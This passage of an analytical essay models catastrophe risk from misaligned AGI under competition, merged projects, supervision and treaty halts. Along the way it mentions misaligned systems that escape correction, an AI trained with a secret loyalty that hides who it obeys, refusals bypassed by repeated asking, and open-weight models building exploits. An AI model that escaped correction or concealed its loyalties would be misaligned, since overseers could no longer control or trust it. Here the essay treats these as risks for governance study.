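| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

With ten outside efforts, each with a risk (bf) of 0.05, most of the total risk comes from outside the joint project. Making the joint project perfectly safe would lower the total risk only from 0.46 to 0.40.

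The risk from an outside effort is its chance of building AGI multiplied by its chance of then failing to align it, so an effort with a 10% chance of building AGI and a 50% chance of failing is as dangerous as one with a 50% chance of building it and a 10% chance of failing. A joint project could lower the first chance by keeping chips and models from outside developers, and the second by publishing alignment methods for them to copy. These aims may conflict, because research on making a system reliable often also helps people make it more capable.

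Outside efforts reduce the benefit of a merger, but they don't make it harmful if their number and risk stay the same. If nobody else is building AGI, merging five projects with a 5% risk each into one with a 5% risk lowers the total risk from 0.23 to 0.05. With ten outside efforts at a bf of 0.05, the same merger lowers it from 0.54 to 0.43. The outside efforts don't change the limit on s at which the merger stops helping, because they multiply the chance of safety by the same factor before and after the merger. But a merger might create outside efforts, for example if it alarmed a foreign government or if researchers left to start their own projects. Four new efforts with a bf of 0.05 would cancel the benefit of this merger.

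### How small yearly risks add up

How long outside efforts continue matters as much as how many there are. If one effort has a 2% chance each year of building an AGI that fails, its chance of doing so within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Ten such efforts would run the same risk in a single year. Over 20 years, the risk from one effort is 33%.

The yearly risk may also change. If it starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year as AGI becomes easier to build, the ten-year total is 49%. If it instead halves every year from 2%, the total never reaches 4%. A joint project that leaves a small yearly risk outside therefore needs a reason to expect that risk to shrink.

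### A joint project that absorbs nobody

A government could start its own AGI project without closing or merging any companies. This would add an attempt, though people might call it centralisation. If five companies each have a 5% risk, the total risk is 23%, and a government project with the same risk raises it to 26%. The total would stay at 23% only if the new project made the companies careful enough to lower each one's risk to about 4%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests that a cautious government project could have some effect of this kind.

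A project that absorbs only some of the companies may still reduce the risk. If it absorbs three of the five and is no riskier than each of them was, three attempts remain (the project and the other two companies), and the total risk falls to 14%.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. If somebody released an AGI this way, retrained copies would count as separate attempts because they might acquire new goals, while unmodified copies wouldn't. If a thousand groups each retrained the model with an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the risk of at least one failure would be about 63%.

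The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

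The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its parameters on 4 November. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index in early 2026. The choice of test can make a large difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because some models have seen the public questions, or very similar ones, in training.

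Hacking ability may be more relevant to catastrophe than a general score. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found it comparable to closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

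AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind the July figure. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and let them attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag had broadly held in a later round of tests, but that open-weight models had become much better at hacking because the whole field had advanced.

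### What the lag buys

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a model of similar ability without safeguards. A joint project that built the first AGI might use a similar lag to prepare for AGIs built by others.

A few months may not be long enough, since a fix protects people only after they install it and can also show attackers where the weakness was. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks by studying fixes that had not yet reached users, and broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

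A pause would also use up a joint project's lead. If a project with a three-month lead over open-weight developers paused for six months, and those developers kept working at the same speed, they would catch up halfway through the pause. They might slow down without new closed models to learn from, but the project could hardly count on that.

Open-weight developers may also have a higher f than a joint project. Safeguards largely failed to impede AISI's hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past this by asking a few more times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not yet cover open ones. This evidence suggests that fewer people would be checking an open-weight AGI for misalignment, but it does not measure the chance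 that the system would be misaligned.

### Secret projects and hidden chips

A government that had agreed not to build AGI might build it in secret. It would need a large number of AI chips, which are much easier to count than researchers or ideas. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly, relies on estimates of how many chips a government could hide.

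Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could trace most of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find all but 1.5% of existing chips.

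The researchers who proposed the plan also estimated how much AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the agreement and the United States enforced its side competently. Their 80% range is 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's total. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 10% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. If China still had a tenth of the world's total, it would have to hide about 15% of its own chips to hide 1.5% of the world's.

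Past smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. That was enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. In one branch of the AI 2040 scenario, the secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is roughly the scale of the past smuggling. But hiding chips should be harder when inspectors from both countries are searching for every one, which didn't happen under the export controls.

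According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that could improve itself rapidly and give its owner a decisive advantage. Developers use computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a project with few chips can't try many ideas.

Copying somebody else's AGI would be quicker. Suppose training the first AGI took three months on 10% of the world's chips. A secret project with the hidden 1.5% could repeat the run in 20 months if it had the full recipe and its chips worked together as well as the original ones. A joint project that had already built AGI would therefore have to guard its methods to keep b low, even if inspectors had found nearly every chip.

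AI 2040 includes a plan to make AI research public, so a secret project would learn about new methods as soon as everyone else did. To address this, AI 2040 proposes making legal AI systems more capable mainly by giving them more chips, because a secret project can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre.

One objection to the estimate is that somebody may discover a far more efficient way to train AI. A human brain is commonly thought to do about a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. Half a million hidden chips might then be enough for many human-level minds, if anyone knew how to build minds that efficient. One reply in a discussion of the plan was that such leaps have been rare, and that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. That makes a breakthrough less likely in any given year, but the chance would still add up over a decade.

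There are also reasons to think the danger is smaller. If AI chips wear out after about five years, a secret project that needs more than ten years would have to replace all its chips without anyone noticing. The fear that leads a government to sign the agreement might also keep it from cheating, but this isn't guaranteed, because a government can think AGI is dangerous for everyone and still want a system slightly better than its rival's.

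One of AI 2040's authors estimated a roughly 10% chance that a secret project would build an AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being caught. Spread evenly over the 11 years from the agreement in 2029, that is slightly under 1% a year. If such a system then had a 50% chance of failing, bf would be 0.05.

The same author thought it much more likely that the agreement itself would collapse or badly weaken, with a chance of around 50% by 2040, or about 6% a year. If the agreement collapsed, many known developers could resume their attempts at once, with far more chips than any secret project had. So m may depend more on whether the agreement lasts than on how well inspectors search for hidden data centres.

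### Stolen models

Someone who steals a model's trained parameters gets the result of the most expensive part of development without paying for it. If they retrain the model, that is a new attempt with a b close to 1.

In the forum commenter's example, a single central project has a 50% chance of theft. With three separate projects, each with a 33% chance, the chance of at least one theft is about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%, because 1 − 0.79^3 is about 0.5.

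The commenter also expected some companies to have much worse security than others. If a hacker's chances of stealing from three companies are 10%, 20% and 60%, attacking all three gives a 71% chance of at least one success. A hacker with time for only one attack would choose the weakest company and still have a 60% chance. A central project with average security would be harder to steal from than the weakest company. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for a national project, describes AI laboratories as unable to adopt the security culture the technology requires.

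Hadshar and Davidson had already answered this kind of argument. They agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, since it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and these could come earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also give spies more ways in, because it would employ more people in more buildings. In the commenter's example, a single project remains safer until stronger attacks raise the chance of a successful theft from it above 70%.

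The government could also protect several companies without merging them, by providing security itself or requiring them to meet a high standard before selling their products. If this cut each of three companies' chance of being robbed to 15%, the chance that at least one would be robbed would be 39%, lower than the 50% for the central project in the example.

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson thought a merger would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attempt the hardest thefts and would want a central project's model more than ever. The merger would then reduce m, the number of outsiders with a stolen model, but might not reduce the most capable outsider's b. The merger could still be worthwhile. If s were 0.1 and each outsider had a bf of 0.05, security improvements that cut m from five to one would lower the total risk from 0.30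 to 0.15.

Theft can also undo a decision to shelve a dangerous model. If a project discovers that a system is misaligned and stops using it but keeps the parameters for research, a thief could run the system without the original monitoring. Deleting the parameters would prevent this, but the project would lose the chance to study what went wrong.

### Why fixed computing thresholds weaken

Governments can try to control outside efforts by requiring permission for training runs above a set amount of computation. This is practical because the largest runs need thousands of chips for months, while most other AI work needs far fewer. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so the number of dangerous runs below a fixed threshold grows each year.

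Suppose training an AGI takes 100,000 chips for three months today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. If each chip had also become ten times as fast, about ten would be enough. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems that now need city-sized data centres may one day need only the hardware of a university department. Inspectors could then no longer rule out cheating, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers.

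A lower threshold would delay AGI training without permission, but not for very long. If the computing power needed to train an AGI halves every year, a threshold at a tenth of today's requirement works for about 3.3 years (log₂ 10). Each further tenfold cut adds about 3.3 years but requires regulators to inspect many more harmless runs. They could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but eventually it would cover ordinary computers.

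Retraining an open-weight or stolen model may also fall below the threshold, even if training that model from scratch would have far exceeded it, because most of the computation has already been done. A rule that counted the computation used to make the starting model would cover such retraining, but inspectors would still have to find a run small enough to hide.

As the legal supply of chips grows, a secret project's share of the total shrinks, which makes the project look less worrying than it is. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that rate and a secret project gained no chips, its share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.1% in three years. This would help a joint project stay ahead. But the secret project would still have all its chips, and by then it might need only an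 eighth as many to train an AGI as it did at the start.

Cheaper training could increase m, the number of outside efforts, as well as b, because more organisations could afford to try. If m rose from two to 50, with a bf of 0.01 for each effort and s at 0.1, the total risk would rise from 0.12 to 0.46. Merging today's leading companies would not directly affect those 50 efforts, although a single project that kept its discoveries secret might slow the fall in training costs. Astral Codex Ten mentions some cheap ways to slow that fall, but says that stopping it completely might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

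### Using a lead for defence

The joint project's first AGI might be able to protect people against later ones, by repairing software, preparing vaccines or watching for attacks. Let d be the chance that these defences contain an outside failure. If defences work or fail separately in each case, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − s)(1 − bf(1 − d))^m.

With s at 0.1 and ten outside efforts each with a bf of 0.05, defences that work 90% of the time lower the total risk from 0.46 to 0.14. This assumes that the defences against each outside system fail independently. If one weakness would defeat them all, the average total risk is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.46, which is also about 0.14, but almost all the remaining outside risk falls in the 10% of cases where the defences don't work at all.

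The defences only help against systems built after they are ready. Suppose the joint project's chance of failing, s, is 0.1. Four outside efforts are certain to build AGI, each at a random moment in the two years after the joint project does, and each has a 0.2 chance of failing. With no defences, the total risk is 0.63. If perfect defences are ready after six months, each outside system has only a one-in-four chance of arriving before them, so each effort's risk falls to 0.05 and the total to 0.27. If the defences are ready after three months, the total is 0.19.

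The AI Futures Project doesn't expect whoever wins the race to AGI to have much of a lead. A joint project would have to divide its lead between making its own system safer and preparing for outsiders' systems. Suppose it has a six-month lead over two outside efforts and needs six months to build its defences. If it builds AGI at once with an s of 0.1, the defences are ready when the outsiders arrive, and the total risk is 0.10. If it first spends four months on extra checks that halve s to 0.05, the outsiders arrive before the defences are ready. If each outsider has a bf of 0.05, the total risk is then 0.14. With a ten-month lead, the checks would be the better choice.

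### Using a lead for enforcement

A joint project could instead use its lead to stop outsiders from building AGI. It might help inspectors find hidden chips, or its government might sabotage foreign projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that a national project be part of an offensive counterintelligence effort that works from the beginning to disrupt adversaries' similar projects.

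Successful enforcement lowers b, while defence limits the harm without changing b. If outside efforts carry a combined risk of 2% a year, stopping them after three years limits their contribution to about 6%, compared with 33% if they continue for 20 years. But enforcement has to continue as AGI gets cheaper to build. If supervision lapsed after ten years, the yearly risk might be much higher than when supervision began.

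Announcing enforcement in advance could make outsiders more dangerous. A government that expects a rival to disable its project has a reason to hide it, finish sooner and skip tests. If this fear doubled each effort's risk from 0.05 to 0.10 in the example with four outside efforts and defences ready after six months, the total risk would rise from 0.27 to 0.41. A joint project might avoid some of that increase by promising to leave others alone or to share its benefits with them, if they believed the promise.

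Both uses of a lead work only if the joint project aligns its own system. If that system is misaligned and escapes correction, later outside efforts don't change the total risk, because one failure is enough. If the joint project wrongly believes its system is aligned, it may give the system control over other people's computers to protect them, which would make the failure harder to reverse.

Late outside efforts stop mattering once people can reliably prevent them or survive their failures. Until then, an effort that falls behind the joint project can still be dangerous, because an AGI built ten years late can still release a pathogen. If the outside risk started at 2% a year and better defences halved it every year, the total risk remaining after five years would be about 0.1%. If it stayed at 2% a year, each decade would be as dangerous as the one before.

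## Comparing competition, one project, many supervised projects and a halt

The main options are open competition, one joint project, several companies under strict supervision, and a halt, which is an enforced agreement that nobody may build AGI. We can compare them with one calculation that includes shared causes, separate failures and outside efforts.

Suppose five companies are trying to build AGI. There is a 0.1 chance (c) that a flaw makes every system misaligned. Without that flaw, each company still has a 0.1 chance (r) of failing for its own reasons, and a joint project would have the same chance (s). Two outside efforts (m) are beyond any authority's control. Each has a 0.2 chance (b) of building AGI and, if it does, a 0.25 chance (f) of failing for its own reasons. The probabilities here and in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates, and one failure is enough for a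 catastrophe unless the example says otherwise.

- **Open competition:** 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)^n = 0.47
- **One joint project:** 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)(1 − bf)^m = 0.27
- **A halt:** 1 − [(1 − c)(1 − bf)^m + c(1 − b)^m] = 0.12

The formula for a halt is longer because a shared flaw does no harm if nobody builds AGI. If there is no flaw, each outside effort avoids catastrophe with probability 0.95, and both do with probability 0.9025. If there is a flaw, anyone who builds AGI causes a catastrophe, so the world is safe only if neither effort builds it, which has probability 0.8², or 0.64. The overall chance of safety is 0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.64, or about 0.876. In this calculation a joint project always builds AGI, so a shared flaw always causes a catastrophe.

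The formula for competition has no separate term for outside efforts. Under competition there is no authority to evade, so the five developers already include everyone who is trying to build AGI. If two smaller efforts were also under way, the total would be 0.52.

Supervision leaves five companies making attempts but lowers each one's separate risk. If it halves r to 0.05 and the two outside efforts remain, the total risk is 0.37. To match the joint project's 0.27, supervisors would have to cut r to about 0.02.

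### Changing one number at a time

The table shows how the totals respond when one part of the example changes. Supervised companies have an r of 0.05 throughout.

| | Open competition | Five supervised companies | One project | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| The joint project is poor (s = 0.4) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| More efforts escape control (m = 4, b = 0.6) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
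| Aligned systems contain half of lone failures | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| A shared flaw is likely (c = 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

A joint project with an s of 0.4 is slightly worse than open competition. The break-even s for five projects at this r is 0.41 if outside efforts are the same either way.

The third row looks bad for every arrangement that relies on an authority, including a halt. But if the same four efforts would exist anyway, competition has a total of 0.72 and is again the worst of the four arrangements.

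In the fourth row, a lone failure is one that happens while at least one other project has an aligned AGI. Competition benefits most from containment because it has the most systems that could contain a failure. But even if they contained every lone failure, competition's total would be 0.17, about the same as for a joint project with the same protection. Competition has a clearly lower total than one project only if aligned systems can contain several failures at once. If they can do so whenever they are in the majority, competition's total falls to 0.11, about the same as for a halt.

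When a shared flaw is likely, the number of companies has little effect on the risk from a misaligned system. Merging five companies into one lowers that risk by four percentage points, while a halt lowers it by 57.

### When one project could beat a halt

If outside efforts are equally common and equally dangerous under a halt and a joint project, the halt always has the lower total, because the joint project adds an attempt of its own. Even if the project were careful enough to bring s to zero, its total would still be 0.19, because it would be building AGI with a method that might have a shared flaw.

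A joint project could have the lower total if it did much more than a halt to control outside efforts. It might share its products with countries that agreed not to compete, or use its AGI to find hidden data centres. If it stopped every outside effort, its total would be 0.19. A halt with two outside efforts would have the same total if each had about a 0.32 chance of building AGI, instead of the 0.2 in the example. The joint project would therefore have the lower total if governments were much more tempted to cheat on a ban than to stay out of a project that rewarded them for joining.

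The benefits of AGI could also justify the extra risk of building it. Suppose a world with aligned AGI is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The joint project has an expected value of 73. A permanent halt has an 88% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it does equally well if a world without AGI is worth about 83. Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases and end poverty might value a world without it at less than 83 and so prefer the joint project, while someone content with existing technology might prefer the halt.

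Most proposed halts, however, are meant to be temporary. If the joint project then went ahead with nothing learned, and outsiders made no further attempts, the total would be 0.27, the same as if it had started at once. If researchers used the time to halve s and had an even chance of finding and fixing any shared flaw, the total would be 0.20. On these assumptions, the delay lowers the total only because of the research done in the meantime.

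A halt could also collapse. If it collapsed straight back into open competition, choosing a halt would be worse than choosing the joint project whenever the chance of collapse exceeded about 42%. If companies then raced harder, with more chips, and r rose to 0.2, the threshold would fall to 25%. A joint project could break up too, which would raise both thresholds.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

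Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains one of the most detailed designs for a joint project, based on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. According to *An international AGI project*, Forethought's overview of the same research, most of the benefits would come from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States run the project day to day.

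The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% and countries in good standing 10%, leaving 23% for later members and companies. Votes would be allocated according to shares, except that companies would get none.

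Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, including which company builds the AGI, when to deploy a model, and what limits to set on the values it learns, for instance to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. The United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the shares, barely enough to pass a major decision.

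Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved and inspectors checked that the model could not automate much AI research. Non-member countries that obeyed the same limit would receive a share of the project's profits and access to some of its models. Those that broke the limit would lose all trade related to AI.

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its model's parameters and give each founding country only a part, so that no single government could take the whole model.

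In the calculation, this design reduces n and tries to lower m and b by paying outsiders to cooperate. It could also lower s, because a project with a temporary monopoly could slow down during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Forethought thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable.

One clause could weaken the effect on n by letting the project hire "one or more companies" to do the work. If two of them trained separate AGIs, the project would include two attempts. The arrangement also depends on China. If China stayed out and ignored the limit, the most capable rival effort would remain outside the project.

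Allies might have to bargain hard to get the United States to join. Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to build a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. If the bargaining failed and they built the rival project, the attempt to create a single project would have added another developer.

The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, for two reasons. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone now seems likely to be milder than the author had thought, so there would be less need for an organisation that can slow it down. Ordinary commercial incentives may also be enough to solve alignment, in which case each company's p is small and a merger would remove little risk. Forethought has no current plans to take the research further.

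The author also worried from the beginning about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentration of power, and thought well-regulated private development was the best alternative for limiting that concentration.

### Slow development by dozens of companies

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040 and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

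Kokotajlo explains the reasoning in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. The governments would first ban the rapid intelligence explosions that automated AI research could cause. Companies would have to publish their training methods and what their research data centres were doing, but not their customers' conversations. Without secret methods or sudden leaps, other companies would catch up, and no company or government would have the only powerful AI.

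*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country would supervise its own companies, with no single world regulator, and everyone else could check what those companies were doing. Training would resume under these rules only after a long period of negotiation, so the plan includes a short halt.

In the 2030s, development would pause again once AIs were roughly as capable as the best human experts. Companies would first have independently trained AIs monitor one another. Later, very large numbers of AIs that seemed honest would work on more reliable alignment methods. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

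Plan A would be extremely dangerous with so many developers if each had an ordinary level of separate risk. Thirty companies with an r of 0.1 and a c of 0.1 have a total risk of 0.96. Lowering the total to 0.15 without changing c would require an r of about 0.002.

Plan A might get closer to such a low figure than competition could, because companies would have more time and outsiders could point out their mistakes. Publishing every method would also make the companies' systems more alike, so more of the remaining risk would come from shared flaws. Plan A's safety therefore depends mostly on whether outside researchers would find a shared flaw before the companies built AGI that had it.

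Kokotajlo says people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about misaligned AI for many years, expect the plan to fail at an earlier stage. They think decision-makers will approve systems that only seem aligned, well before anyone has trustworthy AI researchers. In an open regime, dozens of companies might then copy the approved design.

He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and Plan A gives only a 5–20% chance of that happening. Under current conditions, he thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of their AIs.

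The AI Futures Project has tested some of these ideas in about a hundred role-playing exercises, with people acting as governments, companies and AIs. Roughly ten started from Plan A, and on average they ended much better than the rest. But those exercises began with the United States and China already willing to make a deal, which may be the hardest part.

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage either side from leaving the agreement. Each government could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, because these would either have a built-in switch for doing so or stand in a third country. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with roughly the number of chips that existed when the agreement began, instead of ten or a hundred times as many.

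One critic objected that this would let each government cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The start of a dangerous training run may also be harder to detect than a nuclear attack, which shows up on radar. The critic added that Plan A has no agreed way to settle disputes without resorting to destruction. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better structure but thought even the loose version would be much better than a secret race.

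He is sympathetic to a complete shutdown, which AI 2040 calls Plan S, and says he might switch to it if it were more feasible and stable. His main objection is that a new president could abandon the agreement before anyone had made progress on alignment. He also worries that a secret project might eventually overtake a world that had stopped development, whereas under Plan A the legal projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead. The halt formula omits the first problem and includes the second only through b.

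### A treaty that halts development

MIRI researchers wrote the most detailed draft agreement for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would stop development before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

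The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. This limit is a thousandth of the one in the Intelsat design and about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help inspectors find any kept elsewhere. A country that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If it still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the work.

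The most controversial part is a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after about four years, a run of 10^22 operations could do what once took 10^24. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so they would be easier to track through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

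In the calculation, the treaty removes the leading companies' attempts and is meant to lower b for everyone else. The number of countries it covers matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

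The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, wide agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. So the treaty might eventually lead to a single project, and its supporters disagree with supporters of the Intelsat plan partly about when that project should begin.

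Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty. They also write that if leaders came to suspect, years into the treaty, that somebody was secretly building a superintelligence, those leaders would have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build one themselves. Their decision would depend partly on how many chips a secret project could hide.

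### Regulating companies instead of merging them

Supervision could reduce the risk without a new international project or a ban. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. When a reader asked what other rules they had in mind, one of them mentioned safety tests, transparency, protection against theft, limits on computing power and perhaps licences, but admitted not having thought much about the question.

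Rules could also stop one company from pulling far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its competitors the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Competitors would then have less reason to rush, but more of them could try to develop systems near the frontier. The total risk would fall only if the first effect were larger.

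Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One possible rule would reserve 80% of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20% for research. He expects a slower American industry to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones. If he is right, domestic regulation could lower both r and the outside risk.

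Supervisors would need to know what companies were doing. Kokotajlo prefers publishing everything, because private auditors might become corrupt or make mistakes that nobody else could catch. But he would be very happy with several independent auditors who could check companies' answers against the underlying data.

The commenter who proposed the urn of AI systems counted supervision this strict as centralisation, and would also have counted a government stopping every company until safety improved. Hadshar and Davidson used the word only for a single pre-training project, because only that would give one organisation sole control of an extremely powerful technology.

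A strict regulator can limit the number of attempts to build AGI as much as a merger can. If it lets only one of five companies train an AGI, there is one attempt, as there would be if all five merged. But under regulation the companies would still have their own staff, money and owners, and could expose one another's misconduct or challenge the regulator in court. Strict regulation could therefore achieve much of what a merger does for safety while leaving power more widely spread.

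The note also describes a mixture of the two. A central project would do only pre-training and safety tests, and would then have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. This would limit the project's influence. But if five companies each retrained a shared model far enough, there could be five new attempts, all of which would inherit any flaw in the original model.

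Hadshar and Davidson think the quality of an arrangement matters much more than whether it has one project or several. In the example, the total for a joint project is 0.20 if s is 0.02 and 0.51 if s is 0.4. The total for five supervised companies is 0.27 if r is 0.02 and 0.52 if supervision achieves nothing. Each range is wider than the 0.10 gap between the two arrangements in the first row of the table. But good versions of both arrangements may be available in the same circumstances, because both need a competent US government.

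Political will may decide which arrangements are possible. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) links political will to how much time developers would have for safety work. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years, and the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months. By these estimates, regulation in one country could provide more time than a company can, but much less than a treaty.

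### Concentration of power

The formulas cover only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. They leave out wars between countries that fear falling behind, terrorists' use of AI and the loss of most people's jobs. They also omit concentration of power, which matters most for a decision about mergers because a joint project could build an aligned AGI and still give a few people control over everyone else.

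Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways a merger would concentrate power. The joint project would have more resources than any company had before the merger. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, because it wouldn't have to compete for customers by offering good products quickly and cheaply. If it kept those systems for itself, other people and businesses would be much weaker by comparison.

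A single project would probably also work more closely with the US government, because a president has time to deal with one organisation but not with ten. The project and the government would then be less independent of each other, which would make a coup easier. Somebody inside the project could also train the AI to have a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public but would obey one person in a crisis. This would be harder to detect with fewer independent experts.

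Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could sell access to the project's models, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey such rules once it had enormous power. A monopoly has no rival that could take its customers if it treated them badly, so it would lose nothing by ignoring its charter unless somebody could enforce it.

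Kokotajlo has the same worry, and it is one of the main reasons Plan A lets so many companies catch up. He adds that several companies are not enough, since a dozen chief executives and a few presidents could still agree to rule the world together. Publishing how every AI was trained would help the public notice secret loyalties and hidden political bias. He thinks a complete shutdown might be the only plan that would prevent concentration of power better than Plan A.

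A halt has its own dangers, since governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They think that if a company built an aligned superintelligence today, one to ten people might control it. A halt would give governments time to decide who should control such a system before anyone had one.

We can add concentration of power to the calculation by assuming a permanent dictatorship is as bad as a takeover by misaligned AI. Suppose that if five supervised companies avoid a misaligned AGI, there is still a 5% chance that a small group seizes permanent power. Their chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.63 × 0.95, or about 0.60. The joint project has a 0.73 chance of avoiding misalignment, so it remains the better choice unless its chance of ending in dictatorship after avoiding misalignment is above about 18%.

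That threshold is much lower for someone optimistic about alignment. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below 10%, and doubt that merging would reduce it significantly, because China would probably speed up and regulation could control much of the racing between American companies. Suppose the risk is 8% with several regulated companies and 7% with one project. If the companies again have a 5% chance of ending in dictatorship, merging does more harm than good once the single project's chance of ending in dictatorship exceeds about 6%.

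Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who favour a merger largely because they think AGI will probably be aligned, which makes who controls it their first concern. Someone who expects most AGIs to be misaligned has less reason to worry about who would control an aligned one.

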